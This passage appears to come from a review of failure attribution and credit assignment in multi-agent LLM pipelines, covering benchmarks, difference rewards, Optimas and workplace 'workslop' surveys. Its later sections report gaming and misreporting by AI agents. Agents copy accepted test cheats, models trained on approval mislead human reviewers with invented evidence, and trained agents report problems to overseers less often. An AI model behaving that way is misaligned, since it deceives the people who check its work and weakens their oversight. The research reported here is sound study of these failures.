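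Liao and colleagues' system traces which later steps used each piece of information, looks for loops in which agents make no progress, and picks up to four candidate errors. A model then judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run, without rerunning anything. On the hand-crafted runs, its lead over the earlier system is only two runs out of 58. Its lead on the other part is also uncertain, since Wang and colleagues reported 52% for their own system, not 45.6%. Their figure may be higher because they gave their system the correct answers.

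In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small Qwen model, each with a different prompt, review the model's judgements, then trained the model on those reviews. Of the 42 program-assembled test runs, the trained model identified the right agent in 29 (69%) and the right step in 16 (38%), with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. None of these results comes from the strongest current models, which may do better.

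#### Right agent, wrong step

Naming the agent responsible for a failure is easier than naming the step, partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.77% of the hand-crafted runs but the right step in only 6.90%, so it usually named the wrong step even when it had the right agent.

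In *DeFA* (2026), a simple method that reads the log step by step found the exact step in 27.2% of Who&When runs but came within three steps in 60.9%. That may be close enough for a developer who reads the surrounding steps, but in the help-page run, being off by one step would lead the developer to repair the verifier instead of the researcher.

#### Planted errors

A newer benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, doesn't need people to judge the cause of each failure. It replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, injects one error, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs with known causes. Models now find the error in single-agent runs so reliably that *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes those runs as "nearly saturated" and tests only on multi-agent runs. A single planted error is probably easier to find than the cause of a natural failure, which may involve several mistakes, some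 of them harmless.

### What the log has to contain

TraceElephant records what each agent received as well as what it wrote. Chen and colleagues collected its 220 failures from three agent systems, including a coding agent working alone. To see how much each part of the record mattered, they hid parts of it from a model that could search the log and had the correct answer to each task.

| Available to the model | Right agent | Right step |
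|---|---|---|
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system | 57% | 23% |
| No agent inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

With the full record, the model named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Chen and colleagues report a 76% gain in step accuracy over the bare log, a relative figure that corresponds to an increase of 13 percentage points.

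Inputs matter because the same output can be careless or reasonable depending on what the agent had seen. If the verifier had the bank's page and still approved the two-day figure, the verifier is at fault. If the software had cut that page from the verifier's prompt to save space, the handoff is at fault. A log that records only outputs looks the same in both cases. Chen and colleagues estimate that a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

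Rerunning steps raised step accuracy by only three points, or about six more runs out of 220. The model first picked candidate causes from the log and then tested them, so it could not find a cause it had missed while reading.

Early errors were the hardest to find in one of the systems, Magentic-One. The model found the right step in 52% of runs when the error came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan or a wrong assumption often has no visible effect until a later step fails. This is a serious weakness for pipelines, where a fault in the plan may pass through every other stage before anyone notices.

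### Disagreement about the right answer

A method can't be much more accurate than the labels used to score it, and people often disagree about the cause of a failure. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed the uncertain cases, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent caused the failure and 0.64 on which step did. On this scale, 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

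Agreement seems to be much lower when annotators have no rule to follow. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts mark every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, and only one expert marked 56.1%. Some of the disagreement was about strategy. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might be happy for it to start by writing code.

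They conclude that looking for a single responsible step is often a mistake, and propose ranking steps by how many experts marked them. Scored against these rankings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 0.44 on hand-crafted systems and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. This shows that models can find plausible causes. But matching a ranking is easier than naming one exact step, so the result doesn't establish In and colleagues' claim that the low scores on Who&When were mainly due to the benchmark.

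Some of the apparent errors may come from the choice of rule. Xia and colleagues found that models often blamed verifiers wrongly, because earlier mistakes first become visible when someone checks the work. Blaming the verifier for the help page is an error of this kind under the earliest-error rule, but it is correct under TraceElephant's rule. A team that compares scores from the two benchmarks, or trains a model on one and uses it with the other, should check that the labels follow the rule that fits its purpose.

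The fault may also lie in the task itself, as with the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, even if no agent made a mistake. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a system that runs code and tests to decide whether the agent or the task caused a failure. The system's best version agreed with human annotators at about 0.83 on a scale similar to the one above, while the annotators agreed with one another at 0.929. Deciding between agent and task is a much coarser judgement than naming the step responsible, but it is sensible to make it first.

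### Whether a rerun is the same run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that one can't tell from a log whether an event caused a failure or merely happened in the same run. They want anyone who blames part of an agent's history for a failure to restore the run at that point, change only that part, and let the agent continue.

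This works only if the restored run is the same as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed program chose the actions, so no language model could add variation. The restored runs differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20%. The saved files were identical, but they left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers saved that too, every restored run matched.

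Two obvious checks would have missed the problem, since the restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 states and the final grades never changed. The differences might not matter to a team that cares only about pass or fail, though an agent could react to them in ways that a fixed program can't. They would matter more to a team measuring effort, because an extra tool failure means extra work even when the final result is the same.

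Shah's software reports how often replayed actions match the originals, but Shah published no figure for this and validated the method only on simulated runs. With real tools, rerunning the shop's refund step ten times could pay the customer ten times, so the team would need a copy of the shop with a fake payment system.

### When the work passes but costs more to use

All of these methods start from a failed run. If the coding agent pastes the currency formula into eleven files and every test passes, then $Z(\tau)$ is already 0, and a corrected step has no failure to reverse. None of the benchmarks would count the duplication as a failure, even though a developer later spends an extra afternoon finding the copies.

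The way researchers collect failures widens this gap. According to *ReCast* (2026), *Who&When Pro* keeps an injected error only if it turns a success into a failure. It discards an error that leaves the final answer correct but doubles the next agent's work, so a model trained on the benchmark gets no examples of this kind. The discarded runs could be useful for studying how much extra work an error makes for the recipient, because the cause is already known. Researchers could give a recipient the versions with and without the error and compare the effort.

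#### Using effort as the outcome

Shapley values don't require a pass-or-fail result, and Shah's outcome score can be any number from 0 to 1. A team could use the recipient's effort as the outcome instead. Suppose the coding agent pastes the eleven copies, a reviewer approves them, and a developer then adds pounds. The table gives invented averages for the developer's time.

| Kept from the original run | Developer's time |
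|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5 hours |
| The coding agent's code | 4 hours |
| The reviewer's approval | 3 hours |
| Both | 5 hours |

The original run cost the developer 2.5 hours more than a fresh attempt at both stages would have. The coding agent's share is

$\phi_{\text{code}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(4 - 2.5) + (5 - 3)\right] = 1.75 \text{ hours}$

and the reviewer's is

$\phi_{\text{review}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(3 - 2.5) + (5 - 4)\right] = 0.75 \text{ hours}$

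The shares divide the extra 2.5 hours between the two stages, but a stage's share isn't the time saved by repairing that stage alone. Redoing only the review would cut the developer's time from 5 hours to 4, and redoing only the code would cut it to 3. A more careful review that takes an extra hour would therefore only break even, unless several developers later work on the same code.

The rules that name one step are harder to adapt. Almost every step changes the recipient's effort a little, so a team would have to decide how much saved time makes a step decisive. The coding agent might be responsible if the threshold is an hour, but a planner who didn't mention other currencies might be responsible if it is ten minutes.

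The shares would also depend on the recipient and the next task, like any measure of downstream usability. If a strong agent found all eleven copies in seconds, the coding agent's share would fall to almost nothing.

Measuring effort takes many more trials than checking whether a run passes. If developers' times typically differ from the average by two hours, detecting a one-hour difference between two versions takes about 63 developers per version, or roughly 250 for the four versions in the table. Redoing the coding step with the same agent might also produce eleven copies every time, so the team would need to substitute code from another agent or a person.

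Swapping a whole stage's output takes less work than looking for the exact step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which an agent fixes a series of bugs in the same codebase. The agent fixed 58.9% of the bugs when it started each time from a correct version, and 36.5% when it inherited its own earlier work. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures. CodeThread and SWE-Maintain made the same kind of swap between developers' code and agents' code. Recording the recipient's time or tokens in such a swap would show which stage makes later work take longer or use more tokens, even when every version passes its tests. The team could then examine that stage's log for the step to change.

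## Rewarding a stage for what happens downstream

Once a team can measure how a stage's output affects later work, it can use that measurement as a reward. In reinforcement learning, software runs an agent many times, scores each attempt, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A local reward is a score for one stage's output, used to train that stage or choose between versions of it.

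The simplest way to make a local reward reflect downstream results is to give every stage the pipeline's final score. Suppose the shop's planner writes a good plan for the euro feature, but the coding agent makes an unrelated mistake and the feature fails. Both agents score 0, so training makes the good plan slightly less likely. On another run, the coding agent gets the feature working despite a bad plan, and both score 1. These errors cancel out eventually, but that can take a very large number of runs.

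### Why one score for every stage is noisy

Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a shared score pushes each agent in the right direction on average. But each agent's update also includes "every other agent's luck", which adds more noise as the team grows. In their tests on school maths problems, a signal that subtracted the teammates' contribution had 41% as much noise as the shared score with three agents and 9% as much with nine.

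With nine agents, the copy trained on the less noisy signal beat the copy trained on the shared score in 24 of 30 comparisons, but with three agents, less noisy signals didn't help. The agents worked in parallel and a router picked one answer, so noise may start to matter at a different team size in a pipeline.

A shared score also rewards agents that contribute nothing, a problem researchers call free-riding. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a team looking for contradictions in a set of documents. A member that makes only wrong claims receives the same reward as the members that found the contradictions.

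Shared scores can still work with enough training. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained teams of up to nine agents on one collective reward, without estimating each agent's contribution. The teams' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%, but working as a team didn't help on coding tasks. All the agents used the same model, so the researchers never had to work out which of several models to change. They present their method as a baseline, and a comparison with individual credit would be needed to show how much the noise in the shared reward reduced the teams' scores.

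### The difference reward

A difference reward is the final result with a stage's actual output, minus the final result with a default output in its place:

$D(o) = E[G \mid o] - E[G \mid d]$

Here $G$ is the final result, $o$ is the stage's output and $d$ is the default.

Take producers A and B from the earlier example, in which A led on the local check by 95% to 85%. If A's output is the default, B's difference reward is its end-to-end success rate minus A's:

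$0.765 - 0.57 = 0.195$

B therefore earns 19.5 points. On any single task, the reward is 1 if only B's output leads to success, −1 if only A's does, and 0 if the results are the same.

The default doesn't depend on what the stage produced, so subtracting its score doesn't change which output is best. The subtraction removes influences that both runs share, such as task difficulty and mistakes by earlier stages. But random events in the later stages can differ between the two runs, and subtracting one score from the other adds the noise from both. Averaging several runs of each version reduces this noise. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) instead keeps the random events after the decision the same in both runs, which requires tools that return repeatable results.

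#### An early test

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the idea on 168 simulated people who each chose one night a week to visit a bar. The bar was most enjoyable with about six visitors, and worse when it was empty or crowded. They compared three rewards:

| Reward for each person | Result |
|---|---|
| An equal share of that night's enjoyment | Poor attendance patterns that got worse over time |
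| The total enjoyment of everyone | The best pattern, but after 6,500 weeks |
| The total, minus what it would have been without that person | The best pattern, more than 30 times sooner |

When only one night counted, the difference reward was about five times as fast as the total. It was easy to calculate because a formula gave the enjoyment for any attendance. In a pipeline, someone usually has to rerun the later stages to find out what the default would have led to.

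#### Choosing the default

Using an empty output as the default can distort credit, because a coding agent that receives a blank plan may behave in ways it never would in normal use. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *The Trace Is the State* that this shifts the credit of every alternative plan by the same amount. The best plan still ranks first, but comparing the planner's credit with the coding agent's becomes misleading, even with more runs.

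Other defaults avoid blank outputs. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* compares a fixed action with the agent's average action, which gives a clearer signal. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) draws the default from the agent's own past actions. For the shop, the default could be another plan by the same planner. The reward would then measure whether the current plan is better than the planner's usual work.

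Chen and colleagues' method, C3, is similar. It returns to the point where an agent wrote a message, samples several alternatives, runs the later agents to the end with each, and compares each alternative's average result with the others'. Chen and colleagues used C3 to train a two-agent team in which one agent planned a solution to a maths problem and the other wrote it. The team solved 82.8% of problems on one benchmark, compared with 74.5% when both agents received the same score. That test limited agents to short answers. With longer answers, C3 improved on the untrained model by only 2.3 points across four benchmarks.

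C3 also had trouble giving credit to early stages. Chen and colleagues split the repeated runs in half and checked whether both halves ranked an agent's alternatives in the same order. For the opening agent in a two-agent chain, the correlation was 0.64. In a ten-agent chain it was 0.01, so the rankings were practically random, mainly because the opening agent's choice had little effect on the final result, though the noise also roughly doubled. Factors other than chain length also mattered, since a workflow with four turns reached 0.46 and a three-agent chain only 0.16.

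### How Optimas learns a local reward

Running every later stage for each candidate output takes a lot of computation. Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, do this for a sample of outputs and train a model to predict the results for the rest. Each stage's predictor, which they call a local reward function, takes the stage's input $x$ and output $y$ and returns a number, $r(x, y)$.

The number doesn't have to equal the final score, but it must rank outputs as the final score would. For any two outputs $y^+$ and $y^-$ from the same input,

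$r(x, y^+) \ge r(x, y^-) \;\Rightarrow\; E[R \mid y^+] \ge E[R \mid y^-]$

where $R$ is the final score. If the shop's coding agent succeeds more often with a plan that lists every file to change, the planner's reward function has to score that plan above a vaguer one, even if the vaguer plan reads better.

Optimas trains and uses the reward functions in five steps:

1. It runs the system up to the chosen stage and samples two outputs from that stage.
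2. It runs the later stages several times from each output and averages the final scores. The output with the higher average becomes $y^+$ and the other $y^-$.
3. It trains the reward function on many such pairs to score $y^+$ higher.
4. It changes the stage to earn a higher local reward. Depending on the stage, this may mean rewriting a prompt, training a model or choosing a different setting. It keeps the change only if the whole system also does better on a small set of test cases.
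5. It collects some new pairs from the changed system, updates the reward functions, and moves on to another stage.

The training loss in the third step is

$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the better plan scores 2 and the worse one 1, the loss is about 0.31. With those scores reversed, it is about 1.31. Training therefore pushes the better plan's score up and the worse one's down.

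The updates in the last step are necessary because a change to one stage can make the reward functions for other stages wrong. Suppose the coding agent learns to find the relevant files by itself. A plan that lists them is then worth less, but the planner's old reward function would still reward it as highly. The reviewer's reward function may also be inaccurate, because it wasn't trained on code like the agent's new output.

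#### Results on five systems

Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. The other methods mostly adjusted one kind of setting, such as prompts (DSPy and TextGrad) or the choice of model (LLMSelector). REINFORCE trained a model directly on final scores. All figures in the table are percentages.

| System and measure | Before | Best other method | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation, accuracy | 21.2 | 21.9 (REINFORCE) | 24.2 |
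| Medical questions, accuracy | 57.5 | 67.9 (LLMSelector) | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search, mean reciprocal rank | 40.7 | 41.4 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Questions needing several documents, F1 | 33.8 | 44.9 (DSPy) | 50.5 |
| Code generation, pass rate | 36.7 | 35.7 (TextGrad) | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method to improve all five systems, and it used about as many system runs as DSPy and TextGrad. DSPy raised the score on multi-document questions by 11 points but lowered product recommendation accuracy by 3.

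Wu and colleagues report that Optimas achieves an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline. For two systems, however, they didn't compare it with the highest-scoring alternative in their own results. For product recommendation they used the unoptimised system, although REINFORCE did better, and for code generation they used TextGrad, although it did worse than no optimisation. With the highest-scoring alternative for every system, the average is about 10.6%. The gains range from 1.2 to 9.1 percentage points.

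The reward functions ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average. GPT-4o, which saw 20 examples before scoring the outputs, ranked 49.5% correctly, no better than chance. A current model might do better, but the result is a reason to check a model's guesses about which output will be more useful downstream against real runs.

Optimas is also limited by changing one stage at a time. Wu and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that it reaches a point where no change to a single stage would help, but changing two stages together still might. For example, if the planner switched to a more precise format that the current coding agent can't read, the final score would fall and Optimas would reject the change, even if a small adjustment to the coding agent would have made the new format better than the old one.

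#### Predicted and measured results

In later experiments, Chen and colleagues trained a predictor on the same runs that C3 used, then compared both with a more thorough set of reruns. The predictor's rankings had a correlation of 0.29 with those reruns, while C3's had 0.69 after only four runs per alternative. Giving the predictor up to four times as much data didn't close the gap. The tasks and measures differed from those in Optimas, so the results don't contradict its findings, but a team should check a learned predictor against fresh runs before training with it.

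Ben-Gal and Tong suggest a safer way to use a prediction, by subtracting it from the real final score. As long as the prediction doesn't depend on the agent's own output, an error in it adds noise but doesn't push training in the wrong direction. In Optimas, an error in the reward function can train a stage to produce worse outputs, and the test on the whole system has to catch it.

### Rewarding outputs that are easy to check

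An output takes less work to use if the recipient can quickly tell whether it is right. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that are easy to check. They first trained a model only to get correct answers to school maths problems. Its accuracy improved, but its solutions became long and strange, and human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate at judging them.

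The researchers then set up a game with three roles. One large model played both provers, with different instructions, and a much smaller model played the verifier.

| Role | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Telling correct solutions from incorrect ones |
| Helpful prover | Writing correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing |
| Sneaky prover | Writing incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing |

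In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from all the earlier provers, then trained the provers against it. The sneaky prover learned to imitate superficial signs of correctness, such as a confident tone, so the verifier couldn't rely on them. Over the rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. This is encouraging because only a small model checked the solutions during training.

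The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow. The right settings might have fixed both problems, but a strong recipient may put little pressure on a producer to be clear.

#### The cost in accuracy

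Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover was less accurate than the model they trained only for correct answers, a loss they call the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. They tried to avoid the loss by training a solver only to get the right answer and a separate translator to rewrite the solution, without changing the answer, so that a verifier could check it.

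The solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model trained in the ordinary game reached 22.3%. That gap may exaggerate the benefit, because the single model had no chance to work through the problem before writing its proof. Kim and Lee also used small, old models and didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. If the approach works with current models, a pipeline could add a translator before a human reviewer without retraining the agent that does the work.

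Being easy to check is only part of being usable. For example, the eleven copies of the shop's currency formula would be quick to check but slow to change.

### How downstream rewards go wrong

#### A strong recipient hides poor work

Suppose a stronger recipient succeeds on 97% of the outputs that pass the local check, whichever producer wrote them. Producer A's end-to-end rate is then about 92% (0.95 × 0.97) and B's about 82% (0.85 × 0.97). B's difference reward falls from +19.5 points to −9.7, although its work is no worse than before. The producer that passes the check more often now earns the higher reward.

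Counting the recipient's effort can correct this. Suppose each completed task is worth $10, and the recipient spends $3 repairing and using each of A's outputs but only $1 on each of B's. A's work is then worth about $6.37 per task and B's about $7.40. If the reward ignored this effort, producers would gradually learn to leave the repairs to the recipient.

#### The producer learns one recipient's habits

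A producer trained with one recipient can learn to suit only that recipient, just as the best format for a handoff note depends on who reads it. It can also learn quirks of the final score. On questions that needed several documents, one of Optimas's reward functions learned to give short answers higher scores, because the final score penalised extra words. The optimised prompt then limited answer length. This suited the benchmark, but a person who wanted an explanation would have found the answers less useful.

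Training with several recipients should reduce the problem, and a team can test for it by holding one recipient back until training is over. Outputs that help every recipient except that one are probably fitted to the others' habits.

Agents also have no reason to help anyone whose results don't count toward their reward. As training went on, Avalon-M1's agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers in two of three test scenarios, though they still almost always refused to take harmful actions themselves. Zarov and colleagues suspect this happened because training didn't reward such reports, but they haven't tested this.

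#### Approval can be won by persuasion

Using a reviewer's approval as the reward creates a different problem, because approval can rise without the work becoming more correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on rewards that imitated human judgement, then had people judge the results under a time limit. For programming, they based the reward on the simple tests that reviewers tended to write. Training raised human approval of the programs by 14.3 percentage points but barely increased how often they were correct. The share of wrong programs that reviewers approved rose by 18.3 points.

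The trained model wrote less readable programs, which still passed every test the reviewers came up with. On questions about a long text, it learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and people approved wrong answers 24.1 points more often under one of the two rewards tested. These were small models from 2023, and the programming reviewers were ten students with ten minutes per program. A current model could be better or worse. The experiment shows why a maintainer's approval may be a good measure of finished work but a risky target for training. Persuasion is less likely to succeed when the recipient tries the next task, because the code has to work with whatever the recipient adds.

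#### Maintenance costs arrive too late

The developer who adds a third currency starts six months after the coding agent finished. By then the team may have replaced the agent, and other people's changes will have affected how long the work takes. Even within a single run, measuring credit can take a lot of computation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, points out that C3's reruns need more computation as the length of the run and the number of messages grow.

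A team could instead simulate the future by having another agent add support for pounds as soon as the euro code passes its tests. It could then train a reward function, as Optimas does, on pairs of programs in which one proved easier to extend. This would take much less time than waiting, but the reward would cover only the kinds of change the team simulated. Rewarding low structural erosion would be simpler still but would probably achieve little, because prompts that halved erosion in SlopCodeBench didn't help agents with later checkpoints.

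### When an accepted cheat becomes an example

A stage's output can also influence later agents by showing them what gets accepted. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents had instructions not to write code to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent that made the faulty test pass had therefore cheated.

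Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled each program accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected if it didn't. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments. The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
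| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| An accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat judged by an AI reviewer, which rejected all but one of 172 | 34% |

Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. Agents did cheat far less than 94% of the time when the reviewer rejected the cheat, but still about five times as often as agents working alone.

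Agents seem to treat the acceptance label as permission to cheat. Telling 68 lone agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough to make 30 of them cheat, without any example to copy. But agents can also learn a working method from the record, which explains why many copied a cheat that the reviewer had rejected. Deleting rejected code from the record might therefore prevent more cheating than labelling it, though Vaid hasn't tested this.

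The timing of warnings mattered. When an honest agent pointed out the faulty test in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the record already showed the cheat as accepted. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and warning the team before work is accepted.

Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents that could each see six neighbours' code, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating carried over to new problems less reliably. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Passing on notes instead of the whole history may therefore stop much of the spread.

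Not every model followed the example. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The tasks were unusual because honest work could never pass. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

These experiments trained no models, so they show the effect of an example rather than of a reward. A reward based on the same visible tests would make the problem worse by rewarding the agent that cheated first and every agent that copied it. A difference reward would also count the cheat as an improvement over honest code. Measuring results further downstream helps only if the final check can distinguish a working program from one written to pass the test.

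## Costs to human recipients and rules on who must answer for them

People also receive work that looks finished but isn't. They then spend part of their working day dealing with it, and surveys have begun to estimate how much.

### Workslop

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance a recipient needs to take the task further. Researchers at Stanford University and the workplace coaching company BetterUp introduced the word in September 2025 after surveying 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions* reports that 40% of them had received workslop in the past month. Recipients spent an average of 1 hour and 56 minutes dealing with each instance, according to Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*.

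BetterUp puts the cost of workslop at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies to the 40% of employees who received it (0.4 × 10,000 × 12 × $186 is about $8.9 million). Averaged over all employees, the cost is about $74 a month.

A later preprint, *Workslop*, reports that 38% of 962 workers had received workslop and lost about 3.4 hours a month to it. That is roughly 2% of a 160-hour working month for the recipients, or 0.8% averaged over all the workers. These results are so close to the first ones that both may come from the same survey, so the preprint shouldn't count as independent confirmation. A separate survey of 2,078 workers by Founder Reports in April 2026, carried by the radio station Q92.3, found that 45% had at some time fixed or redone a colleague's work that they thought relied too heavily on AI, though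 only 7% did so regularly.

All these figures rest on recipients' own estimates of their lost time and their own judgments of whether a document was poor and whether AI was to blame. An irritated person may overestimate the lost time and be too quick to blame AI. The surveys also don't compare workslop with bad work by people, and Axios points out that employees were writing poor memos long before AI. The surveys therefore estimate how much time bad AI-generated work takes up, which could be much more than the time AI has added. To measure the added time, researchers could give people memos written with and without AI, hide which is which, and time them on the same next task, much as Borg and colleagues did with code.

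The figures for senders are even less certain. Axios reports that 18% of those using AI at work admitted sending unhelpful or low-quality AI content. *Why People Create AI "Workslop"* (Niederhoffer, Robichaux and Hancock, 2026), a follow-up article in *Harvard Business Review*, puts the share who did so at least some of the time at 53%. Different cut-offs may explain the gap, but a threefold difference is a reason not to rely on either number.

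### What output figures leave out

Company records don't rely on memory, but they have other problems. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target.

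AI probably caused much of this increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, so the data can't show how much of it came from AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

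Pull requests across the company grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review that includes a human-written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, about nine times as many pull requests received no human review (3.1 × 32/11). The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

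#### Reversals

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly at this company, which is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, because total output rose faster than the share of reverts fell, so colleagues had more reversals to deal with.

A revert rate counts only faults that somebody notices and finds easier to undo than to fix. Nobody would revert the shop's eleven copies of the currency formula, because they work. Less human review could also lower the rate, because fewer people would notice faults. He and his colleagues also looked for bug fixes and found that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, authors were no more likely to open a fix than a new feature. They acknowledge that neither measure covers maintainability.

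#### Review time

After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This delay comes closer to measuring the extra work created by the handoff than the doubled workload does, since twice as many changes would take more time to review however clear they were. The estimate is still rough because developers may use AI for different kinds of changes, and the measured time includes hours when the pull request was waiting.

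A team that measures only how long review takes can also mistake lightly reviewed work for work that is unusually easy to use. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors who didn't own the code they were changing went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members.

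Code review also seems to be getting less thorough elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted pull requests as they had on all pull requests in early 2024. For pull requests with no trace of AI, the figure was 46%. Reviewers may be missing more, or the longer changes may contain more routine code that needs no comment.

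#### Releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Measures of the adopters' output rose less the further they were from typing code.

| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
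| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The fairer comparison is between a 140% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, since both figures exclude agents that work alone. The usual summary pairs the 30% with a 180% rise in coding activity, which includes those agents. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers estimated no effect on releases for these agents because they can't release software.

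Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by treating each stage's output as a combination of what arrives from the stage before and the human effort spent on it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, an assumption made here for illustration, the formula is

$Y = \left[\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right]^{-1/3}$

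where $X$ is the incoming work, $H$ the human effort and $Y$ the stage's output, all starting at 1. Doubling the incoming work raises output by only 21%. Even an unlimited supply raises it by no more than 26% unless people also put in more effort.

This explains well why more code doesn't lead to a proportional increase in software, but it doesn't show that the code is hard to use. Even if every change were perfectly clear, people would still limit the number of releases, because someone has to decide what to ship. A team can also put more changes into each release, and a release may reach nobody. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which accounts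 for much of the maintenance work.

### Causing a fault and having a duty to prevent it

None of these measures determines who should do the extra work. Tracing a failure to a stage identifies its cause, while a duty is a rule, set in advance, about who must prevent or repair a fault. The party that caused a fault is often not the one with the duty to prevent or repair it. In the shop, the coding agent caused the duplicated formula, but the person who submitted the agent's code may have had a duty to read it, and the reviewer may have had a duty to reject it. The developer who adds the third currency neither caused the problem nor could have prevented it, but loses an afternoon to it.

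An agent can cause a fault, but it can't pay compensation or lose its reputation, so a person or an organisation must ultimately answer for the fault. The duty to repair a fault can also fall on someone other than the person who had the duty to prevent it. If a contributor leaves the project, for example, a maintainer may have to fix a fault that the contributor should have caught.

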